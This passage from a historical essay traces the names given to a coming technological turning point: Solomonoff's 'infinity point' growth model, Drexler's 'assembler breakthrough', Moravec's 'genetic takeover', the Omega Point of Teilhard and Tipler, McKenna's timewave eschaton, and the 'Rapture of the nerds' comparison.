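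The assumption about research is more vulnerable. Twice as many researchers may do less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work, and new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how economists allow for both effects. Applying their approach to Solomonoff's model changes the equation for x to dx/dt = Ac^λ x^(1−β), where λ below 1 represents duplication and β above 0 means that ideas become harder to find. Repeating the division above shows that c eventually grows at a rate proportional to c^((1+λ)/(1+β)). This exponent is above 1, and c still becomes infinite, only if λ is greater than β, so the infinity occurs only if duplication and the exhaustion of ideas are limited. Solomonoff's own equations have λ = 1 and β = 0, which makes the exponent 2.

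### Forty years and then eleven

To attach a date to the model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. He put the number of creative people in computer science at several thousand at most, and used ten thousand machines as their equivalent. These would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, it would fall by a factor of about a thousand in forty years, to 100 million dollars. He started the model at that point. Ten million dollars a year would then buy a tenth of a community, so R = 0.1, and the infinity point would be about eleven years away. Counting from 1985, the model starts in 2025 and reaches infinity in about 2036.

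These dates are for hardware only. Sandberg points out that the model implicitly starts when machines reach near-human intelligence, because before then computers add little to the effective community. If Milestone B came late, cheap hardware would be available before the theory was.

In "afterthoughts" printed with the paper, Solomonoff said his figure for the cost of a brain might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At his rate of price decline, that would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. But he thought his estimate of the machine needed to match the community was too high by at least as much, so the errors would tend to cancel.

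Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to happen. He wrote that infinities of this kind in science usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point. He doubted the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Its cost had fallen only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming for "several more orders of magnitude", but expecting progress beyond that required faith based on past performance. "Though infinity is a bit high," he concluded, a gain of at least a hundredfold in the eleven years seemed very likely, and that would be Milestone G.

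A hundredfold gain requires the equations to hold almost until the infinity point. With R = 0.1, c reaches 2 after 5.3 years, 10 after 9.8 years and 100 only about six weeks before the infinity point. By then, a dollar must buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, in addition to the thousandfold gain of the previous forty years, and prices must be halving every two weeks. Solomonoff gives no separate argument for the figure of 100. A tenfold gain would have been much easier to defend, since a dollar would need to buy only 87 times as much computing as at the start, with prices halving about every five months.

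Ord explains that if each round of improvement in a feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, growth may still be faster than any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time. This is a problem for the two-week halvings, because factories need time to produce a new generation of chips, however many researchers are designing it.

Ord retells the model in a simpler form, in which computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and becomes infinite after four years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before because every artificial researcher speeds up at once. In Solomonoff's equations, machines bought earlier do not improve when prices fall, and near the end each doubling of x takes about 71% as long as the last. The doubling time shrinks more slowly than in Ord's version, but the total time is still finite.

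### What the name describes

"Infinity point" describes the equations exactly, since c becomes infinite at T. It fits the mathematics better than "singularity" fits Vinge's subject, because Vinge had no function that became infinite and later denied that his singularity needed one. But the phrase refers to the part of the model that Solomonoff didn't believe, since he expected a very large but finite gain.

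The name "infinity point" expresses only one of Bostrom's three claims, Verticality. To show what that would be like, Solomonoff listed inventions and discoveries of the previous century, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear fission, lasers and digital computers. Each might take a person years to understand. He suggested that a scientific community a hundred times as large could present people with all of them in one year.

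Solomonoff's paper discusses superintelligence, but his equations hardly represent it. He thought the most important abilities of intelligent machines would come from being much more intelligent than people, but c only measures capacity in human units, so a hundred communities of ordinary computer scientists would produce the same curve. He came closer to describing superintelligence in his afterthoughts, where he argued that a machine n times as large would do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share everything, while human colleagues share their thoughts mostly through speech. He never added this to the model. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "singularity" and assigns the model to accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress, but not to the emergence of superintelligence.

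Solomonoff's "infinity point" does not involve unpredictability, and he came close to arguing the opposite. He thought people should be able to get the machines to explain each new technology in terms they could understand. If that proved impossible, he wrote, "man would be foolish indeed to use it in any way". He therefore assumed that people could refuse a technology, a choice the goldfish in Vinge's analogy does not have.

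He also expected the machines to forecast the effects of social decisions much better than anyone had before, because they would have better models and more computing power. Their forecasts would still have limits, because publishing a forecast can change what happens. Several different forecasts might each come true if announced, including one in which many people get hurt and another in which nobody does. Someone would then have to choose which to publish, and he suggested giving the machine ethical guidelines or leaving the choice to a human intermediary. He thought people near the infinity point would see further ahead than people in 1985, but he was not certain that they would use the knowledge wisely.

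### Why it did not spread

Solomonoff hardly used "infinity point" as a name. The phrase occurs twice in his paper, first in his general remark about infinities in science and then, in quotation marks, in the cost example. When he discusses the social effects, he returns to "Milestone G". The abstract of *The time scale of artificial intelligence* mentions the milestones but not the infinity point.

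Vinge's first use of "singularity" in print was nearly as casual, so a casual start cannot be the whole explanation. But Vinge used the word again in *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986 and built an essay around it in 1993, while the biographies of Solomonoff connect "infinity point" only with the 1985 paper. The place of publication probably mattered too. Vinge's piece ran in *Omni*, a popular magazine, while Solomonoff's five pages appeared in an artificial intelligence issue of *Human Systems Management*. It is reasonable to guess that few AI researchers read that journal. More than forty years later, Ord still places the paper in a "little-known earlier literature", which confirms that it stayed obscure but doesn't explain why.

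Solomonoff also had no department or students to repeat the phrase. His widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that he worked for most of his life without academic or industrial support, and from 1970 through a one-man company, Oxbridge Research. When he lectured on algorithmic probability at local universities, students fell asleep or left by the side door. Her account documents his isolation, but it is an inference that this helped keep the phrase from spreading.

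Solomonoff's model eventually attracted admirers, but most of them still used Vinge's word. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, a chapter in a memorial volume for Solomonoff, calls the 1985 model arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological Singularity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) names a "Solomonoff's law", but takes the law's wording from a 1996 text by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and calls the outcome a singularity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses the model as an early example of its subject, and the philosopher David Thorstad lists Solomonoff's paper among defences of the "singularity hypothesis". All of these writers discussed the model more than twenty-five years after its publication, when the idea already had a well-known name, which is probably the main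 reason they did not adopt his term.

One exception is Eray Özkural, a computer scientist who had corresponded with Solomonoff. In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2013), another chapter in the memorial volume, he uses the phrase "infinity point hypothesis" in both the text and a section heading, but immediately adds that it is also known as the singularity. He calls the 1985 paper the first on the subject, which overlooks Good's earlier work.

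While Solomonoff was alive, the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with technological risks, published a biography of him that describes the infinity point as an early version of the "Singularity" that the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized. Grace Solomonoff uses almost the same sentence.

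## Names taken from a technology: Drexler's "assembler breakthrough" and Moravec's "genetic takeover"

Vinge and Solomonoff both borrowed their terms from mathematics. In the three years after Solomonoff's paper, two widely read books described much the same prospect in other words. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the turning point the "assembler breakthrough", after a machine that nobody had built. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who had objected to "singularity" in 1982, took the term "genetic takeover" from a theory that life began in clay.

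### Assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler divides technology into two styles. Bulk technology, which runs from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in "unruly herds". Molecular technology, or nanotechnology, would put individual atoms and molecules where engineers want them. It would do this with assemblers, molecular machines that build structures atom by atom under the control of a program. Drexler's best evidence that assemblers are possible is the ribosome, a molecular machine in living cells that builds proteins following instructions in RNA.

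He expected events to go roughly like this:

1. Biochemists learn to design proteins that fold into predictable shapes, and get bacteria to make them. Some of these proteins become the motors, bearings and arms of the first crude assemblers.
2. The crude assemblers build better ones out of tougher materials.
3. Engineers, who have seen this coming, already have designs for things to build. Drexler calls this "design-ahead". It is possible because scientists know the physics of molecules well enough to simulate a machine before anyone can make it.
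4. Assemblers copy themselves, and manufactured goods become very cheap.
5. AI systems do the engineering. They design hardware about a million times faster than people can, and assemblers build it.

The last step could come earlier, since AI would also help to design the first assemblers.

The "assembler breakthrough" is the moment when the first assemblers work. Most of the change comes after it, but Drexler expected the change to be abrupt because designs would already be waiting for assemblers to build them. Similarly, a town whose writers had stored up manuscripts for years would publish many books in the month it got its first printing press, even if nobody was writing any faster.

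The copying is fast too, but it is ordinary exponential growth. In Drexler's example, one assembler copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are more than 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw materials long before. Every doubling takes the same 1,000 seconds, so the number of assemblers never becomes infinite, unlike the size of the research community in Solomonoff's model.

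### The leading force

Drexler wanted people to prepare for the breakthrough, and much of his strategy depends on who achieves it first, whom he calls the "leading force". He presumes that some government or group of governments will control this force. A country can fall several years behind in ordinary weapons and still keep a rough military balance, but with self-copying machines or advanced AI, he writes, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Writing during the Cold War, he wanted the democracies to lead.

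A simple, destructive replicator would be far easier to design than a defence against it, so the period just after the breakthrough would be dangerous. Drexler suggests that the leading force give the public only limited assemblers, which make only what their builders have programmed them to make. Researchers could experiment inside sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would incinerate their contents if anyone tried to open them. The leading force might also destroy its records of how it made the first assemblers, to slow imitators.

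All this would allow time to develop "active shields", nanomachines that fight dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight bacteria. If automated engineering runs a million times faster than human engineering, it could do a million years' worth of human work on the shields in one year.

Drexler's name therefore has a practical use that Vinge's lacks, because it names a deadline for preparing institutions and policies. Vinge's *Omni* piece warned novelists of a point they could not see past.

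### Fast engineers and a visible finish line

The phrase "assembler breakthrough" mainly conveys one of Bostrom's three claims, Verticality. Marvin Minsky, who wrote the foreword to Drexler's book, thought that once the stacking of atoms began, fifty years could bring more change than there had been since "near-medieval times".

Superintelligence plays a smaller part in Drexler's account. His automated engineers would outdo any human team at design, but he doubted they would need to resemble a person. He describes one proposal in which many simple programs sell one another services, some suggesting changes to a design and others analysing them. Such a system might produce extraordinary designs as evolution has produced extraordinary organisms, "perhaps in a comparably mindless fashion". The system would not be an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense, because Good required such a machine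 to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

Even where Drexler imagines AI systems that think more like people, he emphasises their speed, which would give them "more time for second thoughts". Vinge thought speed alone was a poor guide to what superhuman minds would be like. In *Technological Singularity* he calls a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight. Still, a group of engineers working a million times faster than normal would finish a century's work in under an hour, and everyone else might find it hard to distinguish the effect from that of genius.

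Drexler rejected Unpredictability. He argued that nobody can predict the content of future science, because that would mean already knowing it, but that a designer can show a future device would work under known laws. Leonardo da Vinci understood levers and geometry, so he could draw workable ball bearings some three hundred years before anyone could make them. His flying machines failed because he had no science of aerodynamics. Drexler thought the laws governing ordinary matter were now well enough established for designers to anticipate nanotechnology as Leonardo had anticipated ball bearings. He compared technical competition to a race towards the limits of natural law, in which people can work out where the race ends but not which route the runners will take or how fast they will go.

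This is a good argument about hardware, but it addresses only part of Vinge's worry. A novelist could use physics to work out how strong a future starship's hull might be, but not who would be aboard or what they would want, and those were the things Vinge found he could not write.

### Nanotechnology without superintelligence

The names "assembler breakthrough" and "Singularity" would apply to different events if nanotechnology arrived without superintelligence, or the reverse. In 1998, Bostrom expected that nanotechnology alone would bring very fast progress by the standards of the day, but not a singularity. People would still have to design the complicated machines and medical instruments that assemblers could build, and he thought it would take several years before nanotechnology made most things. Superintelligence alone might still count as a singularity, because the world could become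 radically different in a very short time, even if nobody could turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

Vinge agreed that nanotechnology alone would not be enough, and was more pessimistic about it than Bostrom. He expected tools and design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. He considered Verticality only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. In his 1993 essay, he had already predicted that without superhuman minds, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

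Design-ahead is a partial answer to both of them. If engineers had spent ten years preparing designs, the first few years after the breakthrough could be spectacular. But once those designs were used up, progress would slow to the speed at which human engineers work. Drexler's scenario also needs the automated engineers to keep up the pace.

So assemblers alone would bring about Drexler's "assembler breakthrough" but not Vinge's "singularity", and superintelligence alone would do the reverse. Bostrom thought either technology would fairly soon lead to the other. If he was right, the difference would matter for only a few years, which would help explain why many people treated the two names as interchangeable.

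### Clay, genes and robots

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is about what robots might become. Its central idea comes from A. G. Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow who was trying to explain how life could have started. In a modern cell, DNA carries the instructions for making proteins, but the cell needs proteins to copy its DNA, so it is hard to see how either could have come first.

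Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things to evolve were crystals of clay. A crystal grows layer by layer, and a pattern of defects in one layer may carry over to the next. When the crystal breaks, the pieces can seed new crystals with the same pattern. Patterns that helped crystals grow and spread would have become more common through natural selection, even though the crystals weren't alive. Some crystals may have done better with organic molecules attached to them. These molecules would have become more elaborate until they could copy themselves and no longer needed the clay. Cairns-Smith compared the clay to the scaffolding that holds up a stone arch until the last stone is in place. He called the replacement of one hereditary material by another a "genetic takeover".

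Moravec thought a new takeover was under way. People pass on a great deal of information outside their genes, from languages to engine designs. This culture still depends on living people, but machines do more of the work of maintaining and extending it every year. Once they can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, he wrote, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". Richard Dawkins had made much the same connection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), where he wondered whether a robot Cairns-Smith would one day write a book called *Electronic Takeover*.

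In this comparison people take the place of the clay, though Moravec did not mean to belittle them. The title of his book presents the machines as humanity's children, and he also described a way for people to join them. In one passage a robot surgeon scans a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, replaces each layer with a computer simulation, and lets the patient check that nothing feels different before going on to the next. At the end the skull is empty and the patient wakes up in a new body.

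Vinge used the same theory more reassuringly in 1993. Cairns-Smith had suggested that biological life began as an adjunct to crystals, and Vinge cited this as a precedent for building superhuman intelligence out of people and computers together. Moravec's term emphasizes the end of that story, when the crystals are no longer necessary. Most origin-of-life researchers have not adopted the clay theory, but Moravec needed it only as an illustration.

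### A takeover has no date

"Genetic takeover" names a gradual process. As when one language replaces another, we can ask how far it has gone, but nobody can say on which day it happened. Moravec gives a condition for its completion, but machines could meet it after fifty years or fifty thousand. His other word, "postbiological", describes the world that results. His forecasts were about computers rather than the takeover. He expected a supercomputer to match the human brain's processing power by about 2010, and a personal computer to do so by about 2030.

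A genetic takeover does not require superintelligence either. In Cairns-Smith's theory, organic molecules, which had no intelligence, took over because they were better at copying themselves. A colony of mining robots no smarter than ants would be postbiological if it could repair and reproduce itself and had outlasted the people who built it. Moravec expected machines to become far more intelligent than people, but his terms would also fit a world in which they never did.

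Moravec comes closest to Unpredictability when he writes that the coming world may deserve the word "supernatural". But he then describes that world in detail, including robots whose limbs branch repeatedly into a vast number of tiny fingers.

Moravec's vocabulary fits his earlier objection to Vinge's word "singularity", which implies a sudden break that Moravec did not believe in. A takeover can be gradual, and someone who has moved into a machine is part of the new order rather than left behind by it.

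Vinge's 1993 essay draws on Moravec's timetable but calls the coming era "Posthuman" rather than adopting his term "postbiological". It reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with Moravec that computer hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain.

### Vinge's word in both circles

Moravec's website at Carnegie Mellon University later carried a copy of Vinge's essay in a folder called "book98". The name suggests that the folder held material for his next book, *Robot*, which Oxford University Press had planned to publish in autumn 1998. Moravec evidently thought the essay worth keeping and sharing, but that is little evidence that he had changed his mind about the word.

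Near the end of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler uses a short name of his own when he imagines great-grandchildren asking what life was like before "the Breakthrough". An editorial in the magazine COMPUTE! (1987) repeated the passage and assured readers that Drexler was not "a mystic on the fringes of modern science". In his discussion of strategy, Drexler also writes about "the coming breakthroughs" rather than a singularity.

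By 2000 the people around Drexler were using Vinge's word. Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the public for nanotechnology, and from 19 to 21 May 2000 it held a gathering in Palo Alto called "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity", which combined the name of his book with Vinge's term. In *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, Grigg (2000) forwarded an announcement of the event to an email list. The announcement names Drexler among the expected attendees and refers several times to the "run-up to Singularity", leaving out "the", as Stiegler's character did in 1989.

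The organisers used the word "Singularity" but disagreed with the idea behind it. The event's page, the Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), says that some people call the coming future a "Singularity" beyond which "our best projections are useless", but adds, "Foresight disagrees." Participants were to discuss what they could know about that future and how to influence it. Drexler had taken the same position in 1986, whereas Vinge had chosen the word because he believed the opposite.

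They had also broadened it. In an earlier announcement, forwarded in *Re: See you there!* (Kittlitz, 2000), the institute listed eight things it expected within one to three decades, including "strong" nanotechnology, encrypted private currencies, the end of ageing, and "advanced machine intelligence (call it what you will)". Superhuman minds, the essence of the Singularity for Vinge, had become at most one item among eight. "Assembler breakthrough" would have been too narrow a title for such a list, and "breakthrough" alone too ordinary, which may be why the organisers chose "Singularity", though they gave no reason. Christine Peterson, the institute's executive director, signed the February announcement, so the title is not evidence that Drexler used the word. He and Vinge had both attended the previous year's gathering and could easily have discussed it.

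Some of the sessions returned to the question that Bostrom and Vinge had discussed. The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), a list of topics, includes a session on whether nanotechnology would directly cause much faster economic growth. Josh Hall, who later wrote about Solomonoff's model, was to lead another. According to its description, mature nanotechnology would make building a spaceship in a garage as feasible as building a wagon in a barn had once been, but the question was "will you be able to design it?" Not everyone who attended was a believer. Atkins (2000), in *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, found the weekend excellent for meeting people but was surprised at "how conservative many of the people there were".

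Meanwhile the assembler itself was becoming less popular. Nobody had built one, and designers of molecular manufacturing turned to the nanofactory, in which fixed machinery puts products together in stages and nothing needs to copy itself in the open. Drexler helped to make a short film about such a factory in 2005. In notes of a conversation published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015), he pointed out that "universal assembler" had been a section heading in his book, and said he had never argued that assemblers could be universal in the strongest sense. By then he had also moved away from "nanotechnology", the word he had made famous, and preferred "atomically precise manufacturing". The historian McCray (2013) observed in *The Once & Future Nano King* that Drexler's new book, *Radical Abundance*, described a better future without using the older term.

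## Religious names: the Omega Point, the eschaton and the Rapture

Moravec thought the coming world might deserve to be called "supernatural", but he took his own terms from chemistry and biology. Other writers borrowed theirs from Christian teaching about the end of the world. Writers who used "Omega Point" or "eschaton" mostly meant what the words imply, while "technorapture" and "the Rapture for nerds" were jokes.

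### Teilhard's Omega Point

"Omega Point" is older than Ulam's "essential singularity". Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, used it in *The Phenomenon of Man*, which he finished around 1940. The Church would not let him publish the book, and it came out only after his death.

Teilhard saw a single trend in the history of the universe, in which matter forms more and more complex arrangements, from atoms to cells to animals with brains, and consciousness grows with complexity. Human beings add a layer of thought around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. Since the Earth is round, a growing population cannot spread out for ever, so people press together and their minds become more closely connected. Teilhard expected this convergence to end at what he called the Omega Point, after the last letter of the Greek alphabet. In the Book of Revelation,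 Christ says, "I am Alpha and Omega". In *Terence McKenna's Psychedelic Compressionism*, St John (2023) summarises Teilhard's view as evolution culminating in "a fully realized Christ".

Most biologists reject the idea that evolution has a goal. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces well in present conditions, which for much of life has meant staying as simple as a bacterium.

The future Teilhard described includes a mind greater than any human one, but it is a collective mind made of people. The science-fiction writer David Brin disliked the usual version of this idea, in which one vast being absorbs everybody and thinks one thought at a time. Teilhard had tried to answer that objection by arguing that "union differentiates", meaning that people would become more fully themselves by joining, as the cells of a body become more specialised.

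Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, reports the philosopher Eric Steinhart's argument that much of the later thinking about the Singularity is indebted to Teilhard, who had favoured genetic engineering and foreseen a worldwide communications network. The ideas are similar, but people could have reached them independently by considering the telephone and the radio. The debt is much clearer for Frank Tipler, who adopted Teilhard's term "Omega Point", and Terence McKenna, whose mother had urged him to read Teilhard's book.

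### Tipler's Omega Point

Tipler, an American mathematical physicist, gave the name a physical meaning in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), which he wrote with the cosmologist John Barrow. He developed the theory alone in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994).

The theory requires the universe to stop expanding and collapse into a final singularity. Life must first have spread everywhere in the form of computers, because flesh could not survive the heat. The collapse must be faster in some directions than in others, because the computers get their energy from the resulting temperature differences. Light must also be able to cross the whole shrinking universe repeatedly until the end, so that signals can still travel between all its parts.

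Under these conditions, Tipler argued, the computers could carry out infinitely many steps in the finite time remaining. They could perform a trillion steps in half of that time, another trillion in half of what was left, and so on without end, because the remaining time can always be halved again. The end would come at a definite moment by an outside clock, but minds running on the computers would never reach it. The physicist Freeman Dyson had proposed the opposite arrangement in 1979, in which life survives in an ever-expanding universe by thinking more and more slowly.

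Tipler (1989) argued in *The Omega Point as Eschaton* that the final minds, with unlimited computing power, could simulate every human who ever lived. He therefore predicted a "universal resurrection", although he assumed that a personality dies with its brain. He identified the Omega Point with an all-knowing, all-powerful and personal God, and said he had derived all this from cosmology and computer science, without revelation.

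Vinge used a black hole's singularity as a comparison, but Tipler's Omega Point would be a singularity in the physicist's sense, the last state of a collapsing universe. It could not happen within the next few billion years. Superhuman machines come near the beginning of Tipler's account, as the means by which life leaves the Earth. A reader could accept all of Vinge's 1993 essay and still reject the Omega Point, because the essay has no bearing on whether the universe will collapse.

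The collapse began to look unlikely in 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Tipler replied that life would eventually reverse this by destroying ordinary matter on an enormous scale, so his theory depends on another feat by hypothetical beings.

According to Counterbalance, a website on science and religion, other scientists had already "attacked aggressively" Tipler's scientific claims. The cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing the 1994 book in *Nature*, called it a masterpiece of pseudoscience. The physicist David Deutsch adopted part of the physics but rejected the theological conclusions. Wolfhart Pannenberg, the German theologian whose questions Tipler had set out to answer, was more welcoming. He saw a chance for physics and theology to come closer, but thought a Christian version would need changes, including room for the problem of evil.

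### McKenna's eschaton

McKenna (1946–2000), an American lecturer and writer on psychedelic drugs, wanted a much nearer end than Teilhard's. Asked how he differed from Teilhard, he said, "he's me without drugs or immediacy." St John adds that McKenna thought people would find his position more credible if he too had put the event in the remote future.

In 1971 McKenna and his brother Dennis took large quantities of hallucinogenic mushrooms at La Chorrera, in the Colombian Amazon. McKenna came away with a theory that the universe produces "novelty", meaning new and more complex connections, ever faster. He called the end of this process the "eschaton", theologians' word for the end of the world, from the Greek for "last thing". He also called it "concrescence", the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's term for the growing together of many things into one.

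McKenna also used the language of black holes. In *Timewave Zero and Language*, a magazine article from the 1990s, he describes something like a black hole that is massive in time instead of in gravity. In his account, history is the brief disturbance before it, which lasts some fifty thousand years, until "all life is melted down in the presence of the singularity". His followers repeated the word. Alternative Culture Magazine (2010) explains that at a certain point in his theory "a singularity is reached which is the end of history".

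McKenna derived his timewave, a graph of novelty, from the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. The book has 64 hexagrams, each a stack of six broken or unbroken lines. He took them in their traditional order and counted how many lines change from each hexagram to the next. The first has six unbroken lines and the second six broken ones, so the first count is 6. He then used many further steps to turn the 64 counts into 384 numbers, as many as there are lines in the hexagrams.

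Peter Meyer, who programmed the timewave software, explains the rest in *The Mathematical Definition of the Timewave* (1999). For a moment x days before the end, the value of the wave is:

y(x) = … + 64v(x/64) + v(x) + v(64x)/64 + …

Here v runs through the 384 numbers, joined by straight lines, and then repeats. The series continues forever in both directions. Multiplying x by 64 moves every term along one place and makes it 64 times larger, so y(64x) = 64y(x), and the graph has the same shape at every scale. McKenna interpreted low values as high novelty. Cycles of about 4,300 years, 67 years, 384 days, 6 days and two and a quarter hours all end at the same instant, and each repeats the pattern of the previous one 64 times as fast. Infinitely many cycles fit in before the end, just as infinitely many doublings fit in before the date when a hyperbola becomes infinite, but the timewave goes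 to zero instead of infinity.

The user of the formula has to choose the end date, because x counts backwards from it. *Seventies Dreams and 21st Century Realities* (Whitesides and Hoopes, 2012) traces McKenna's choices. The first was his birthday, 16 November 1971, which passed without incident. By 1975 he had decided that the last 67-year cycle began with the bombing of Hiroshima. The cycle lasts 64 × 384 = 24,576 days, so one that began on 6 August 1945 would end on 18 November 2012.

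In 1983 a revised textbook on the ancient Maya gave 21 December 2012 as the end of a 5,125-year cycle in their calendar, and McKenna moved his date by about a month to match. He remembered this differently in a May 1999 interview with the science writer John Horgan, reprinted in Scientific American's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?* (2012). McKenna said he had already predicted 21 December when he learned that the Maya had chosen the same day, which he called a "huge" coincidence. Whitesides and Hoopes's evidence indicates that the two dates were originally about a month apart, and McKenna himself had mentioned a gap of 34 days in a 1985 talk.

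In 1996, Matthew Watkins, a British mathematician who liked much of McKenna's other work, found a worse problem. He noted in *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?* that one step in the procedure reverses the sign of half of the 64 numbers. A footnote in the software manual called this step the "half twist" and described the reason for it as "not well understood at present". Without it, the numbers change and the resulting wave no longer matches the history that had persuaded McKenna. According to Watkins, McKenna conceded that the theory seemed to have "no basis in rational thought".

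The concession did not last. Another enthusiast revised the numbers, and in March 1999 McKenna told a radio caller that he was still keeping to 2012. Two months later Horgan asked whether he really thought the apocalypse would come on that day, and McKenna answered, "Well… No."

McKenna's eschaton covers two of Bostrom's three claims, Verticality and Unpredictability. He called it "a prediction of an unpredictable event". It does not require the third, superintelligence, since he told Horgan that the cause might be an intelligent computer, a time machine, an alien spaceship or an asteroid. In McKenna's account, the end already exists and draws history towards it, so inventions are effects of the end rather than its cause, as they are for Vinge.

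People in the counterculture still mixed the two ideas. McKenna welcomed technology, whereas José Argüelles, the other main promoter of 2012, wanted to leave it behind. IEET's *An Insufficiently Advanced Technology For McKenna's Magical 2012* compares McKenna with Ray Kurzweil, and *Predictions of 2012* notes that beliefs about the date gradually became mixed with "concepts of singularity". After the date passed, few people outside McKenna's circle used "concrescence". "Eschaton" was more successful in fiction, where Charles Stross had used it as the name of a superhuman AI in his novel *Singularity Sky* (2003).

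### The Rapture

The Rapture is a much more specific belief than the end of the world. From the 1830s the preacher John Darby taught that Christ would take true believers up from the Earth in immortal bodies, leaving everyone else behind to face a time of suffering. The doctrine became very popular among American evangelicals. In a 1980s poll, 39% of Americans agreed that nuclear war was inevitable and that the Rapture would follow it. Americans could therefore understand a joke about the Rapture without an explanation.

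Vinge made the comparison himself in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), in which a man thinks he has missed the Second Coming. The first use of either "techno-rapture" or "rapture of the nerds" is unknown. The earliest dated example found of the nerd version is in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where, according to SF Encyclopedia, a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The novel's heroes belong to an elite force that guards ordinary humanity against the descendants of uploaded minds living on Jupiter, so anyone on their side who used the phrase would probably mean it unkindly. The usual form later became "rapture of the nerds", which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a comic novel in 2012.

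The earliest dated example of "technorapture" is from June 1999. In *On our way to the technorapture*, a review of three books for the business magazine *Red Herring*, Williams (1999) reports that the Extropians "jokingly" used the word for the strange period they expected by the 2030s, when people would escape the limits of the human body. If Williams is right, the Extropians were already using the word to mock something they believed in, and somebody may well have written it on their email list years earlier.

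Some of the jokes came from believers. The Extropians were laughing at themselves, and Kurzweil later put a picture of himself as a street-corner prophet of doom into his own book. Outsiders usually meant the comparison to religion as an accusation. By 2011 "Geek Rapture" was common enough that a believer writing under the name Singularity Utopia published an exasperated reply.

"Rapture" fits some versions of the Singularity. Hughes (2012), himself a leading transhumanist, observes in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that most Singularitarians, the Singularity's committed followers, expect to be among the lucky people who merge with superintelligence. He quotes Moravec's *Robot*, in which being eaten by faster minds may be the routine fate of "humans who dally too long on slow Earth". The word is a poor fit for Vinge's *Omni* piece, in which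 nobody leaves early and the human era ends for everyone, including those who saw it coming.

### The comparison as an argument

Brin made the joke's point seriously in 1998. People have always hoped to reach a higher state, he wrote, usually through prayer, good behaviour or mental discipline. "Techno-transcendentalism" adds knowledge and skill to the list. Its followers had placed their hopes in Marx, Freud, eugenics, nuclear power, space colonies and encryption in turn, often with some contempt for the society around them. Brin wanted people to remember this record when they heard that faster computers would bring an equally great increase in human knowledge and power. He then said that he believed in a coming singularity anyway, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept", which is very close to the hopeful thinking he had just described.

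Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in 2010 that the belief in transcendently intelligent machines and uploaded minds comes from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic tradition, and that Moravec and Kurzweil had spread it through popular science. In both the religious tradition and the newer belief, people feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one soon, and expect to enter it in new bodies. Geraci also pointed out that other visions of robots are common in Japan. This is good evidence for his case, since Japanese engineers have the same technology and would presumably share the apocalyptic vision if it followed from the technology alone.

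Two years later the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared transhumanist and popular Christian ideas of the future in a paper called "The Singularity and the Rapture". Hughes's paper, in the same issue of the journal *Zygon*, gives such hopes a longer and wider history. Saint Paul promised that believers would be changed "in the twinkling of an eye", and a Buddhist text foretells a kingdom without war or want, whose people live for 80,000 years. If such hopes are so widespread, a modern version need not have come from Christianity.

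Hughes reports that most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison. *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011) calls the Singularity "the opposite of religion" because it rests on confidence in human powers instead of faith in supernatural ones. Hughes also found a list of differences on Wikipedia, probably added by a Singularitarian. According to the list, people would cause the Singularity, its outcome is uncertain, it involves no revenge on unbelievers, insiders have no privileges, and belief in it rests on evidence.

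Some of these points are stronger than others. The uncertain outcome is a real difference, because the Singularity might kill everybody, while the Rapture by definition saves believers. The claim about insiders is doubtful, since so many of them expect to go first. The two sides disagree about whether the belief rests on evidence, so listing that as a difference doesn't settle the question.

A better reply is that even a complete resemblance would not show the prediction to be false. Alchemists had spent centuries trying to turn one element into another, often for religious reasons. In 1901 the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford realised that radioactive thorium was turning into another element. By Soddy's account, Rutherford begged him not to call it transmutation, in case people took them for alchemists.

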